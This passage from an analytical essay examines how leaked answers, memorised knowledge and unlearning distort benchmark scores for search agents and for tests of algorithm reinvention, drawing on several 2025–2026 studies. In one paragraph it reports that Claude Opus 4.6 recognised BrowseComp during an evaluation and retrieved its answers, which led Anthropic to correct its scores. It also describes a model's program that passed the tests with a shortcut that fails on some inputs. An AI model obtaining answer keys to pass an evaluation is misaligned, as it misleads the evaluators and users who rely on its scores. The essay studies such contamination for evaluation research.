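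To separate the effects of the three grades, Wang and colleagues borrowed a model from medical statistics that normally estimates how quickly patients recover or die:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t))

Here h(t) is the chance that the agent reaches a correct answer at step t if it has not already done so, and h₀(t) is that chance when no leak has occurred. Each x stands for one grade of leakage and changes from 0 to 1 once a leak of that grade has occurred. The hazard ratio exp(β) is the factor by which a leak of that grade multiplies the chance of reaching a correct answer at each later step.

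For explicit answers, the ratio ranged from 2.2 to 8.9 across the six benchmarks. The highest value, for HLE-149, is based on only five leaking steps, and its 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 to 32. For metadata, the ratio was below 1 on five benchmarks, so the agent reached correct answers more slowly after encountering a suspicious address. This may be because an agent stuck on a harder question sends more queries and so has more chances to come across a test site.

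Retrieving the question's wording without its answer did not reliably help either. On MedMCQA, the agent answered 62% of such questions correctly, compared with 87% overall. But on four of the five benchmarks where the team could estimate the effect, an agent that had seen the wording was significantly more likely to find the answer later.

### Finding the source of a question

The middle grade includes cases where an agent retrieves the article that the question writer used. For example, a question might describe a patient with kidney disease and ask which of two drugs will better prevent a stroke, and the writer took the answer from a published trial. The agent searches, finds the trial report and names the right drug.

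This success shows that the agent can find evidence on a clinical question, but not that it could have worked out the answer from general medical knowledge. A doctor would want the agent to find that trial, and would have less reason to trust an answer it gave without searching.

Valyu is a commercial agent whose search favours curated sources such as PubMed, the main database of medical papers. Wang and colleagues found no leaked answers in its search results for the first 100 MedQA questions. They then tried 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark based on PubMed abstracts, and found what they call severe contamination. The main text of their paper gives the leakage rate as 78%, while the appendix reports leakage on 65 of the 100 questions. However, the original PubMedQA task gives the system the abstract and asks it to judge whether the answer is yes, no or maybe. An agent that searches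 for the abstract has to do an extra step. If the abstract also states the conclusion, the agent's success is doubtful evidence of judgement, but it is good evidence that the agent can find the relevant paper.

The detectors do not show which case applies. The overlap measure finds pages that repeat the wording of a question, so it can miss a source article that the question writer paraphrased. The explicit-answer detector is instructed to count medical literature and clinical guidelines as legitimate retrieval, even if they help the agent deduce the answer, unless the page contains the exact question and answer. That boundary is sensible for a research claim but too generous for a derivation claim, because an agent that reads the result in a textbook has not derived it.

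### Leaked answers compared with the gain from search

Wang and colleagues published enough detail to compare the leaked answers with the whole gain from search. The table below gives their scores and counts for Tongyi Deep Research. The gain is calculated from those figures, as is the last column, which shows how far the score with search would fall if an evaluator left out every question whose answer had leaked.

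| Benchmark | Search off | Search on | Gain (points) | Questions with a leaked answer | Fall without those questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.00% | 91.28% | 2.3 | 34 of 1,273 (2.7%) | 0.2 |
| MMLU, medical | 91.96% | 94.86% | 2.9 | 42 of 544 (7.7%) | 0.2 |
| MedMCQA | 72.47% | 87.34% | 14.9 | 507 of 2,089 (24.3%) | 2.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.45% | 40.61% | 12.2 | 23 of 2,450 (0.9%) | 0.3 |
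| HLE-149 | 15.44% | 24.83% | 9.4 | 3 of 149 (2.0%) | 1.5 |
| Medbullets | 73.15% | 76.17% | 3.0 | 9 of 298 (3.0%) | 0.4 |

The last column depends on the assumption that leaked and unleaked questions are equally hard, which Wang and colleagues also make when they compare groups of questions. A safer calculation, which doesn't need this assumption, is that leaked answers can't have added more points than their share of the questions, even if the agent would otherwise have got all of those questions wrong.

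On MedXpertQA, leaked questions can account for at most 0.9 of the 12.2 points that search added. Leaks that the detector missed are unlikely to explain the rest. If it had found only one leak in ten, there would be 230 leaked questions and the limit would be 9.4 points, still less than the gain. On HLE-149, the limit is 2.0 of 9.4 points, although three leaked questions are too few for a precise estimate.

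On MedMCQA, by contrast, answers leaked on almost a quarter of the questions. Leaks could have added up to 24.3 points, which is more than the whole 14.9-point gain, so the counts alone cannot rule out that leaks explain all of it. But the agent would then have to have failed most of the leaked questions without the leaks, which is unlikely because it answered 72% of the benchmark correctly with search off. If it would have answered 72% of the leaked questions correctly too, the leaks added about 5.4 points. If ordinary search would have helped on these questions as much as on the others, the leaks added about 2.4 points.

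Search added only two or three points on MedQA, MMLU and Medbullets. The upper limit on what illegitimate search could have contributed is at least as large as that gain, so an evaluator can't tell from these figures whether legitimate search helped at all.

The study's main finding is that contamination can inflate performance on HLE-149 by up to 4%. This figure matches the difference between the scores on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on those with no suspicious web address (20.8%). The second group excludes 66 questions flagged only for their addresses, although the study itself concludes that addresses alone do not show whether an agent benefited. Explicit answers could inflate the score on this benchmark by at most 2 points.

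A high leakage rate can also accompany a very small gain in score. Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent, opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it would probably have answered most of those 60 questions correctly anyway. Measuring how much a score depends on leaked pages requires a run without them, because the leakage rate only measures how exposed the test is.

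### Which scores a blocklist could repair

Whether a blocklist is enough depends on the claim. It is the right fix if the claim is that an agent can answer medical exam questions with web access but without the answer key. On MedXpertQA, a blocklist would hardly change the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, blocking the copies on Hugging Face would lower the score of Perplexity's agent by roughly half a point to a point. MedMCQA needs a blocklist most, and a reasonable guess is that the score with one would be around 85%. Its questions are also the hardest to block, because they have spread across revision sites, forums, document-sharing services and Facebook pages, and no list is likely to cover them all.

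On benchmarks where search helped a great deal, blocking the leaks does not make the score valid evidence that the model can reason its way to the answers. Without the leaked questions, Tongyi Deep Research would still score about 40% on MedXpertQA, against 28% with search off. The difference comes from pages it read while working. Some probably supplied a background fact that a fair question could have included, and others probably stated the answer. Neither study separates the two. A claim about reasoning should therefore rest on the 28%, though the model may have memorized some of the answers. On GPQA, the choice of score makes little difference because Perplexity's agents scored about the same either way.

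### Two sets of recommendations

Wang and colleagues want every agent to work in the same isolated sandbox, so that any difference in scores would come from the model or its way of reasoning. They also want commercial agents to show their queries and the pages they open, and favour private tests, newly generated questions and restricted access to published ones.

Han and colleagues propose keeping agents on the live web and filtering it in layers. Evaluators would block known sites, check retrieved pages for the exact text of test questions, and have people or language models read the logs. Developers would report which filters they used along with the filtered score. Han and colleagues also argue that people mainly use search agents to get current information and research topics in depth, so they would prioritize benchmarks written for those uses, such as BrowseComp, which asks for facts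 that are hard to find online, and Mind2Web 2.

The sandbox is suitable for comparing how well models reason from the same material. Valyu's results on PubMedQA show that a curated collection is not necessarily safe, because its compilers also have to remove the sources of the questions. For a claim about how well an agent does research, removing those sources would remove what the agent is supposed to find. Search benchmarks suit that claim better, although a model may be able to answer some of their questions from memory.

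### How developers report Humanity's Last Exam now

Some developers now publish two scores for this benchmark, one with tools and one without. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a run with reasoning only and another in which the model could search the web, open pages and execute code. In the second run, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the benchmark, both in search results and when the model tried to open a page. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then reviewed every transcript for answers taken from such sources, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as incorrect. Han and colleagues had recommended a similar combination of blocklist and audit. Anthropic published the blocklist in an appendix to the card, and had included one in its February 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

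Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives scores for three of the company's models. The scores for Claude Mythos Preview are in an online summary of Anthropic's April card. The summary has the same title as the benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
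| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

These models gain much less from their tools than Sonar Deep Research gained from search in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the models are different and much stronger without tools, and because code execution accounts for an unknown part of the difference. Anthropic's marking rule also lowers the scores with tools a little, because a model that copies an answer it could have worked out gets no credit for the question.

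The scores without tools may also overstate reasoning ability, because Claude Opus 5's training data may include pages that discuss the questions. The benchmark came out in January 2025, and the model's knowledge extends to May 2026.

Reporting elsewhere is less consistent. Zoom publishes *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* because Scale AI's official leaderboard focuses on models without tools. Zoom complains that people confuse scores on the full benchmark with scores on its text-only questions, which are generally higher. This may be why Han and colleagues quote 50.7% for xAI's Grok 4 Heavy with search, while Wang and colleagues quote 44.4%. LLM Reference's online tracker, *HLE With Tools*, lists scores from several developers with no record of the test setup. For one Google DeepMind model, it notes that the published card mentions a search tool but does not describe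 how the test used it.

A reader can't tell from a score like that whether the developer blocked anything. Even a published blocklist may be incomplete, so some evaluators now also check every run. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can build a solution themselves instead of downloading one, blocked addresses that exposed the test's answers or models trained on them. In case the list had missed any, its evaluators also had a language model inspect the files, reasoning and tool calls from all 60 runs.

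## Tests of search ability, where memory is the shortcut

Blocklists and log checks catch answers that an agent copied from the web. They help less when the claim is that an agent can find things, because the main shortcut is then the model's memory. Suppose a teacher sends a student to the library to find out who designed an obscure railway bridge, and the student already knows. She confirms the name in one book and is back in five minutes. Her answer is correct and she did use the library, but the teacher still doesn't know how she would look for something she had never heard of.

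A test of search ability therefore needs questions the model can't answer without searching, and a test that meets this condition at release may not a year later.

### BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are short, easy to check and hard to find. The question writer starts from an answer and describes it through several clues that identify it only in combination. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's creators also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve the questions.

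On the live web, it is hard to tell whether an agent searched badly or the search engine failed to return the right page. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. To build it, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked for web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. 830 questions passed.

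For each question, the collection has labeled evidence documents, which support the question's clues. Those that contain the final answer are called gold documents. The collection also labels hard negatives, which came up in searches for parts of the question but don't support the answer. An average question has 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of them gold, and 76 hard negatives.

These labels let researchers test finding documents separately from reading them. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. When it had to search the collection itself, it answered 35.4% correctly with a modern search tool that matches texts by meaning, and 14.6% with an older one that matches keywords. Most of the difficulty is therefore in finding the documents, and a score depends partly on the quality of the search tool.

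### Closed-book answers to search questions

In May 2026, researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu published *LiveBrowseComp*, which examines how much of a BrowseComp score comes from searching. They first removed all tools from six models. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly. Across BrowseComp and three other benchmarks, the scores without tools ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%.

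These figures are a generous estimate of what the model can answer from memory. The researchers counted a question as answered if any of four attempts was right, and the prompt told the model to make its best educated guess when uncertain. A correct guess also doesn't show that the model had seen the question or its answer key in training, since broad general knowledge may be enough to recognise what the clues describe.

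Two models with similar final scores can rely on memory to very different degrees. With tools, MiniMax M2.5 reached 73.0% on BrowseComp and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 69.8%, again in four attempts. Search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek. That comparison is a little unfair to MiniMax, which had missed fewer questions closed-book and so had less room to improve. As a share of each model's missed questions, the gain was 51% for MiniMax and 62% for DeepSeek.

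Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) assumed in *DeepStress* that the material in BrowseComp-Plus was too recent for current models to know. When they ran the smaller GPT-5 models and several open models of up to 8 billion parameters without search on 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, the scores were almost always close to zero. The assumption seems to hold for these models but not for the much larger ones in the Harbin experiment, so the same question can test search in one model and memory in another.

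Some researchers limit this shortcut by choosing a model that can answer fewer questions from memory. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) uses one component to collect evidence and a separate model to write the answer. It compared two candidates for the second role on 3,869 questions without retrieval. DeepSeek got 36.7% exactly right and Qwen3-32B got 18.6%. It chose Qwen so that the final score would better reflect the evidence collected, though Qwen could still answer some questions without any evidence.

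### Searching a collection with the evidence removed

The Harbin team next removed every evidence and gold document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, leaving the hard negatives and irrelevant pages. The agents could search as usual, but no document they retrieved could support the correct answer.

| Model | Closed-book | Search on, evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
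| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

All six models did worse with this search tool than with none. The researchers conclude that agents often start with a guess and search for confirmation, and that they abandon even a correct guess when they find none.

The team traced the key information in each query to its first appearance. They called a query model-originated if that information first appeared in the model's own reasoning and not in a retrieved document. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds.

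Searching from a guess is reasonable on BrowseComp, because its questions hide the names that a searcher would normally type in. A good human researcher would also propose candidates and check them. More worryingly, the study also found that when an agent retrieved a document supporting the answer, the evidence appeared in its reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

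*EchoSpec* (2026) found the weakness in an earlier step, the search for evidence. Its agents weighed evidence well once they had it, but they often stopped before reaching the primary source when repeated copies of a claim filled the top search results. The share of runs that reached the source fell from 53–72% with one copy to 20–31% with eight.

### What a low score under a heavy blocklist means

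An agent that searches, finds no support and declines to answer is doing what a careful researcher should, but it scores the same as one that answers wrongly. The Harbin experiment may have encouraged agents to decline. Its closed-book prompt required a guess, while its search prompt required rigorous investigation, cross-checking and a note of any uncertainty, and required an answer only when a run reached its limit. Part of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2% may therefore reflect the different instructions, and the scores don't separate refusals from errors.

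Other experiments do separate them, with varying results. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three datasets. On average, one search agent refused to answer 77% of the questions and gave unsupported wrong answers to 13%. A second refused 83% and gave unsupported wrong answers to 8%. Low scores in those tests mostly reflected caution.

Rousseau and colleagues replaced the search engine with a program that wrote a document for each query, which let them control how relevant the results were. When every document was irrelevant, all 12 systems gave a much smaller share of correct answers, but they failed in different ways. Search-R1, a small open search agent, answered 79.2% of questions incorrectly, up from 19.5% with good documents. GPT-5 models set to low reasoning effort tended to abstain, while those set to high effort tended to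 keep searching until they ran out of tool calls.

Training accounts for some of this variation. *EchoSpec* rewarded a model during training only for exactly matching the right answer, so abstaining earned no more than a mistake. Within 100 training steps, the model's abstention rate on questions with the evidence deleted fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

Heavy search restrictions are therefore a problem for evaluators who want to measure reasoning. The agents in the Harbin experiment had the same memory as in the closed-book test plus a search tool, yet they did worse. This contradicts the assumption, in the rule for unequal resources (R and R′), that an extra resource never hurts. If a blocklist removes most of the useful pages, evaluators can't conclude from a low score that the model reasons badly, because it might score higher with no search at all. They can test reasoning more cleanly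 by banning search and supplying any unusual facts in the question.

This inference rests on an experiment with only six models, all of them open-weight (anyone can download their parameters). The questions test whether an agent can identify an obscure fact, so it is only a reasonable guess that an agent working on a proof would be distracted in the same way. The experiment also removed all the evidence, whereas a blocklist is normally meant to remove only answer keys.

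Agents can sometimes answer correctly even when the supporting evidence is missing. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) found 3,321 training questions whose supporting documents were absent from a widely used Wikipedia collection. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once, and 831 on every attempt. The questions come from older sets about well-known facts, which a model is more likely to remember or find on another page.

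A narrow blocklist can affect a benchmark score. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised BrowseComp during an evaluation and obtained its answers. Anthropic then ran an improved detection program over the results and corrected two published scores. In the version where several copies of the model work together, the program flagged 11 questions with unintended solutions. When Anthropic reran those questions with an extended blocklist, the model still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

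Anthropic found three further cases in the single-agent version and marked them wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Each correction amounts to three questions out of 1,266. If Anthropic had marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong, the multi-agent score would have fallen to about 85.9%, and the model would have lost credit for eight questions it could answer without the leaks. Rerunning with the answer key blocked is therefore a fairer test of search ability than marking every flagged answer wrong, though it takes more compute.

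### Questions about the last 90 days

To keep models from answering from memory, the Harbin team created a benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, with 335 questions. Each question depends on at least one fact that was less than 90 days old when the team built the test. That fact may be the answer itself or a clue needed to reach it.

The team started from six regularly updated databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes. They kept recent, little-known events whose details would not change. Trained annotators then turned these events into questions with several clues. In one question, the solver has to identify a short film from hints about its themes and the names of its two production companies.

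Other people checked every question by following the chain of evidence to the answer and looking for alternative answers, using candidates generated by four models. They also searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and the team discarded the question if these were enough. Three more annotators tried each question with web search, and the team dropped it as too easy if any of them solved it within 30 minutes.

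Without tools, every model tested scored below 2%. With tools, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, averaged over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Individual models' scores fell by 14 to 36 points. Human solvers scored 31% on the new test and 30% on BrowseComp, which suggests that the new questions aren't simply harder.

The study attributes the fall to the loss of memory. Its own figures allow a rough check for the six models in the evidence-removal experiment. Suppose that, with search on, a model gets every BrowseComp question right that it could answer closed-book. The rest of its score must then come from the other questions, which gives a minimum for how well it did on them:

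minimum = (score with search − closed-book score) ÷ (100 − closed-book score) × 100

| Model | BrowseComp with search | Closed-book | Minimum on the other questions | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 44.5% | 29% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 22.5% | 50% | 38.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 25.5% | 50% | 31.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 19.7% | 51% | 30.5% |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 21.3% | 48% | 28.5% |
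| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 23.3% | 58% | 33.9% |

Remembered answers could explain MiniMax's entire drop in score from BrowseComp to LiveBrowseComp. Compared with their LiveBrowseComp scores, the other five models scored at least 12 to 24 points higher on the BrowseComp questions they could not answer closed-book. These gaps are approximate, because some of the closed-book figures may cover only the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus. Still, something besides remembering complete answers seems to have helped these five models on BrowseComp.

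One possible explanation is that a model remembers a few likely schools or films and can search for each by name, even if it could not have picked the right one from memory alone. Another is that the search engine may cover obscure pages from the last few weeks less well than older ones. The study used a single search service for all its agents and lists this as a limitation.

Model rankings changed between BrowseComp and the newer LiveBrowseComp. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth, and GLM 5.1 dropped from fourth to seventh. But the four closed models, from OpenAI, ByteDance, Anthropic and Google, took the first four places on LiveBrowseComp and had held four of the first five on BrowseComp. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.74 (1 would mean identical rankings), compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only eleven models, that is weak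 evidence of the large reshuffle that The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reported.

### How long a fresh test stays fresh

Other benchmarks built on recent facts show a similar gap between memory and search. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, with answers based on facts from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% of the English questions with tools and 9.0% without. DeepSeek v3.2, which had held up best on LiveBrowseComp, fell from 51.4% on BrowseComp to 23.0% on EvoBrowseComp. GLM-5, which had scored lower than DeepSeek on LiveBrowseComp, reached 39.2%. The Tencent team allowed only 40 tool calls per question, whereas the Harbin team allowed 250 steps, so rankings on fresh questions may depend on how much searching the evaluator permits.

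Questions labeled "recent" may still be answerable without search. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro without internet access on two benchmarks intended to require up-to-date information, and the model scored 74.3% on FreshQA and 46.5% on SealQA-Hard. It still scored 20.5% on LiveNewsBench's own newly written news questions.

*LiveSearchBench* (2025) mainly varies the age of the facts it tests. It uses the same method to generate questions from changes made to Wikidata, a public database of facts, during 2021 and during 2025. One version of Search-R1 scored 44.9% on the 2021 questions and 18.8% on the 2025 ones. The drop could have occurred because the model could answer fewer of the 2025 questions from memory, or because the search collection covered older facts better.

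Questions about recent facts can also stop testing search once newer models learn those facts in training. LiveBrowseComp's recent facts date from early 2026, and Claude Opus 5, whose knowledge extends to May 2026, may have learned some of them. The Tencent team plans to update its benchmark every year, first removing questions that most leading models can answer without tools. An evaluator using any such test needs to run a closed-book comparison for each new model, because a low score for older models doesn't show that newer ones haven't learned the answers.

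A fixed collection lets evaluators score the search as well as the answer. Chen and colleagues count how many of the labelled evidence documents an agent retrieved. With the better of their two search tools, GPT-5 retrieved 79% of them and answered 70% of the questions correctly. An agent that remembered the answer and ran one search to confirm it would usually retrieve far fewer of these documents, so the count would show that it had hardly searched. The count can also understate how well an agent searched, since the agent may find the same fact on a page that the annotators didn't label.

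## Experiments that remove the answer from the model's memory

An evaluator can rule out memorized answers by asking about last month's events, because the model cannot have learned those answers. This doesn't work for a claim about a famous result, such as "this model could have invented Dijkstra's algorithm". The algorithm finds the shortest route through a network. So many textbooks explain it that a model can recite it even under a search ban, and its answer would be no evidence that it could have invented the algorithm.

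Some researchers have therefore tried to take the result out of the model. They either train an existing model to forget it or train a new model only on text written before the discovery.

### Yang's proposal

Tests of rediscovery are older than the idea of removing the answer from a model's memory. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) proposed giving an AI agent limited materials and checking whether it could reach a known result from them. In one test, the agent gets a large collection of text and some functions for manipulating bits, and has to arrive at Huffman coding, which compresses text by giving common characters shorter codes. But limiting the materials does not limit what a language model remembers, and its training text probably explained Huffman coding many times.

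In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposed unlearning as the remedy, meaning further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. The evaluator picks a known result T, such as a theorem or an algorithm, and lists everything that would reveal it, which Yang calls the forget-closure. This includes proofs and paraphrases of T, the lemmas that lead to it, and chains of facts from which a model could reconstruct it. After making the model unlearn all of this, the evaluator supplies the permitted axioms and tools and asks the model for T.

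A program then marks the answer. For a theorem, a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle checks every step of a formally written proof. For an algorithm, a hidden set of tests checks the code. Yang also asks for evidence that the removed knowledge is really gone, including attempts to recover it with a little retraining, and that the model's general ability has survived.

Many unlearning methods train on two sets of examples at once:

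L = L_forget + λ L_retain

Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize L. The first term shrinks as the model stops producing the material it should forget. The second term stays small as long as the model handles unrelated examples as it did before, and λ sets the weight of this second term. A simple version of the first term reverses ordinary training, so that each adjustment makes the passages to be forgotten less probable.

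Yang ran no experiment, and the proposal relies on methods with known weaknesses. Models can often infer a deleted fact from related ones. Some methods only keep information out of a model's output while leaving it stored in the model, and a little retraining can restore removed material.

The forget-closure, the set of material to be removed along with the answer, has to leave out some of the steps that lead to a theorem. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so including every step would also remove the premises the model is supposed to start from. The evaluator has to decide which steps give the answer away and which are background.

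### Twenty foundational algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) turned the proposal into an experiment in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They removed 20 algorithms, one at a time, from each of three small open-weight models, which produced 60 separately altered models. The algorithms ranged from Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers to Strassen's fast way of multiplying matrices. They included the example Yang had suggested, the Knuth–Morris–Pratt (KMP) method of searching a text for a phrase. The models were Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Gemma-4-12B. The first and third write out long reasoning before they answer.

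To make each model unlearn the algorithm, the researchers first trained it on about 3,000 examples in which the reply to a question about the algorithm amounted to "I don't know". They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several replies and training favours those that earn a reward. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave a reply 1 point if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. The researchers also used about 20,000 unrelated coding and mathematics examples to protect the model's other abilities.

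To check whether the altered models had forgotten the algorithm, the team asked each one roughly 50 questions about it, and DeepSeek judged the replies. On average, 96% of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's replies showed no knowledge of the algorithm, as did 94% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's and 90% of Gemma's.

In the test, a model had to write a program for a task that suited the missing algorithm. It could run code, and a submission passed only if it gave correct outputs within a time limit meant to rule out slower methods. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help: the task alone, a high-level hint about the approach, and a full step-by-step description in words. An attempt could last up to 20 rounds. After a failed submission, the altered model also acted as a verifier and wrote feedback on what had gone wrong.

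Human reviewers then read every program that passed. One of Gemma's programs was meant to find the item that makes up more than half of a list. It checked up to 64 items, picked in a fixed pseudo-random order. The reviewers rejected it because, although it passed all the tests, it would fail on a list where none of the items it checked was the right one. It would also have passed the hidden tests that Yang proposed.

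| Model | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, high-level hint | Unlearned, step-by-step | Algorithms solved at least once without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% | 19 before, 10 after |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% | 17 before, 6 after |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% | 20 before, 11 after |

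Without hints, no model recovered KMP, Strassen's method or seven other algorithms. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms that a competitive programming site rates as easier, but no model recovered any of the 6 it rates as harder. The two reasoning models reinvented Huffman coding in 94% and 99% of attempts.

When the researchers removed the verifier from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the success rate fell from 30.1% to 20.5%, and the model's replies grew shorter until it gave up, a pattern they call thought collapse. With DeepSeek as a stronger verifier, the rate rose to 36.6%. The model solved 10 algorithms in all three cases, so feedback seems only to help a model finish an idea it already has.

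### Successes that may be memories

Dijkstra's algorithm shows how incomplete forgetting makes a success hard to interpret. The models forgot it less thoroughly than any other algorithm, and more than a quarter of the two reasoning models' replies still revealed it. Those models then "reinvented" it in 55.5% and 88.3% of attempts. Gemma did much better after unlearning than before, when it had succeeded in only 52.3% of attempts, so unlearning must have done more than remove the algorithm from its memory.

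Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum, is a better candidate for a real derivation. Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed no knowledge of the algorithm in any of its replies about it, yet still produced it in 96% of attempts. This is not conclusive, because the training rewarded the model for not revealing the algorithm, and a model may keep a skill that it has learned not to mention.

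Zhao and colleagues also removed only one algorithm at a time, so related algorithms stayed in memory. A model without Dijkstra's algorithm could still retain Prim's, which uses a very similar procedure to link all the points of a network with the smallest total length of connections. Adapting Prim's algorithm takes some reasoning, but much less than Dijkstra needed. The task also required a method whose running time grows no faster than the square of the number of points. This implied that such a method exists, and knowing that is a large part of the answer.

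### Failures that may be damage

Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate after unlearning as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to invent these algorithms, since any leftover memory can only help. That would follow if unlearning removed only the memory of the target, but there is good reason to doubt that it does.

The training itself may have discouraged models from deriving the answer. DeepSeek's marking instructions for Dijkstra's algorithm gave no reward to a reply that correctly described the central mechanism, even one presented as a fresh derivation. Yet the later test required models to derive that mechanism. The researchers kept the test's programming tasks out of the training to limit this effect, but it could still carry over.

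Unlearning also damaged other abilities, more in some models than in others. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score on AIME25, a set of American competition mathematics problems, fell from 81.3% to 77.1%, and Gemma's fell from 82.2% to 68.0%. After Gemma unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, which restores text that a compression program has rearranged, its AIME25 score was 45.6%. Gemma's failure to reinvent that transform is hard to interpret, because it had become much worse at mathematics in general.

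The step-by-step condition helps explain why a model fails to recover an algorithm unaided. A model that can build the algorithm from a full description, but never without one, is probably missing the idea. If it fails even with the description, its unaided failure is weak evidence about its ability to invent. The table shows success rates with the step-by-step description for the nine algorithms that no model recovered unaided.

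| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, original | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, unlearned | Gemma-4-12B, original | Gemma-4-12B, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyer–Moore majority vote | 100% | 100% | 85.9% | 87.5% |
| KMP | 100% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| Pollard's rho | 63.3% | 75.0% | 90.6% | 68.8% |
| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler | 96.1% | 100% | 57.8% | 48.4% |
| Strassen | 38.3% | 25.0% | 62.5% | 88.3% |
| Hungarian | 1.6% | 24.2% | 78.9% | 17.2% |
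| Manacher | 99.2% | 31.2% | 93.8% | 15.6% |
| Hierholzer | 50.0% | 4.7% | 71.1% | 13.3% |
| Stoer–Wagner | 75.8% | 22.7% | 93.0% | 6.2% |

The top five rows are reasonably good evidence that at least one of the models lacked the idea, but the bottom four are not. On Stoer–Wagner, which finds the minimum-weight way to cut a network in two, Gemma scored 93% before the algorithm was removed from its memory and 6% after, even though it had the full instructions both times. Part of that gap may exist because the original model remembers the algorithm and barely needs the instructions. Still, if a model can't follow the instructions, its failure to find the algorithm doesn't show that it couldn't have thought of it. I would count about five of the nine failures as well supported.

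When unlearning damages other knowledge, it wrongly penalizes the model, as a search ban does when it takes away a physical constant along with the solution. In Jo and Wilson's terms, leftover memory of the answer raises the guess rate g, and damage to other knowledge raises the slip rate s. Stronger unlearning would lower g but would probably raise s.

### Suppressing only the algorithm's name

Zhao and colleagues also tried a lighter intervention that left the parameters unchanged. While a model was writing, they blocked the word fragments it would need to begin the algorithm's name. They tested four reasoning models this time, adding Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Success without hints fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points, with relative declines of 19% to 39% depending on the model. Success on Euclid's method hardly fell, but on Stoer–Wagner and Pollard's rho, a method for factoring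 whole numbers, the two smaller models dropped from 70% or more to zero.

The researchers conclude that names work as retrieval cues and that models rely too heavily on memory when they solve such problems. However, the block was broader than its description suggests. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking could not write "Dijkstra", it wrote "Dijsktra" and then "DJikstra", so the researchers extended the list round by round. The final list had 42 fragments, including the single letters "D", "d" and "f" and the names of several other algorithms. Scores on general reasoning also fell, by an average of 3.7 points on a programming benchmark and 6.0 on AIME25. Those losses are much smaller than 23.2 points, so general disruption is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

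Blocking a method's name does not remove the model's knowledge of the method. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking could not use Dijkstra's name, it described the method in plain words and still succeeded in 93% of attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence about ordinary closed-book scores than about invention. A fair part of a model's success on textbook problems without search may come from recognising which problem it has been given.

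### Models trained only on old text

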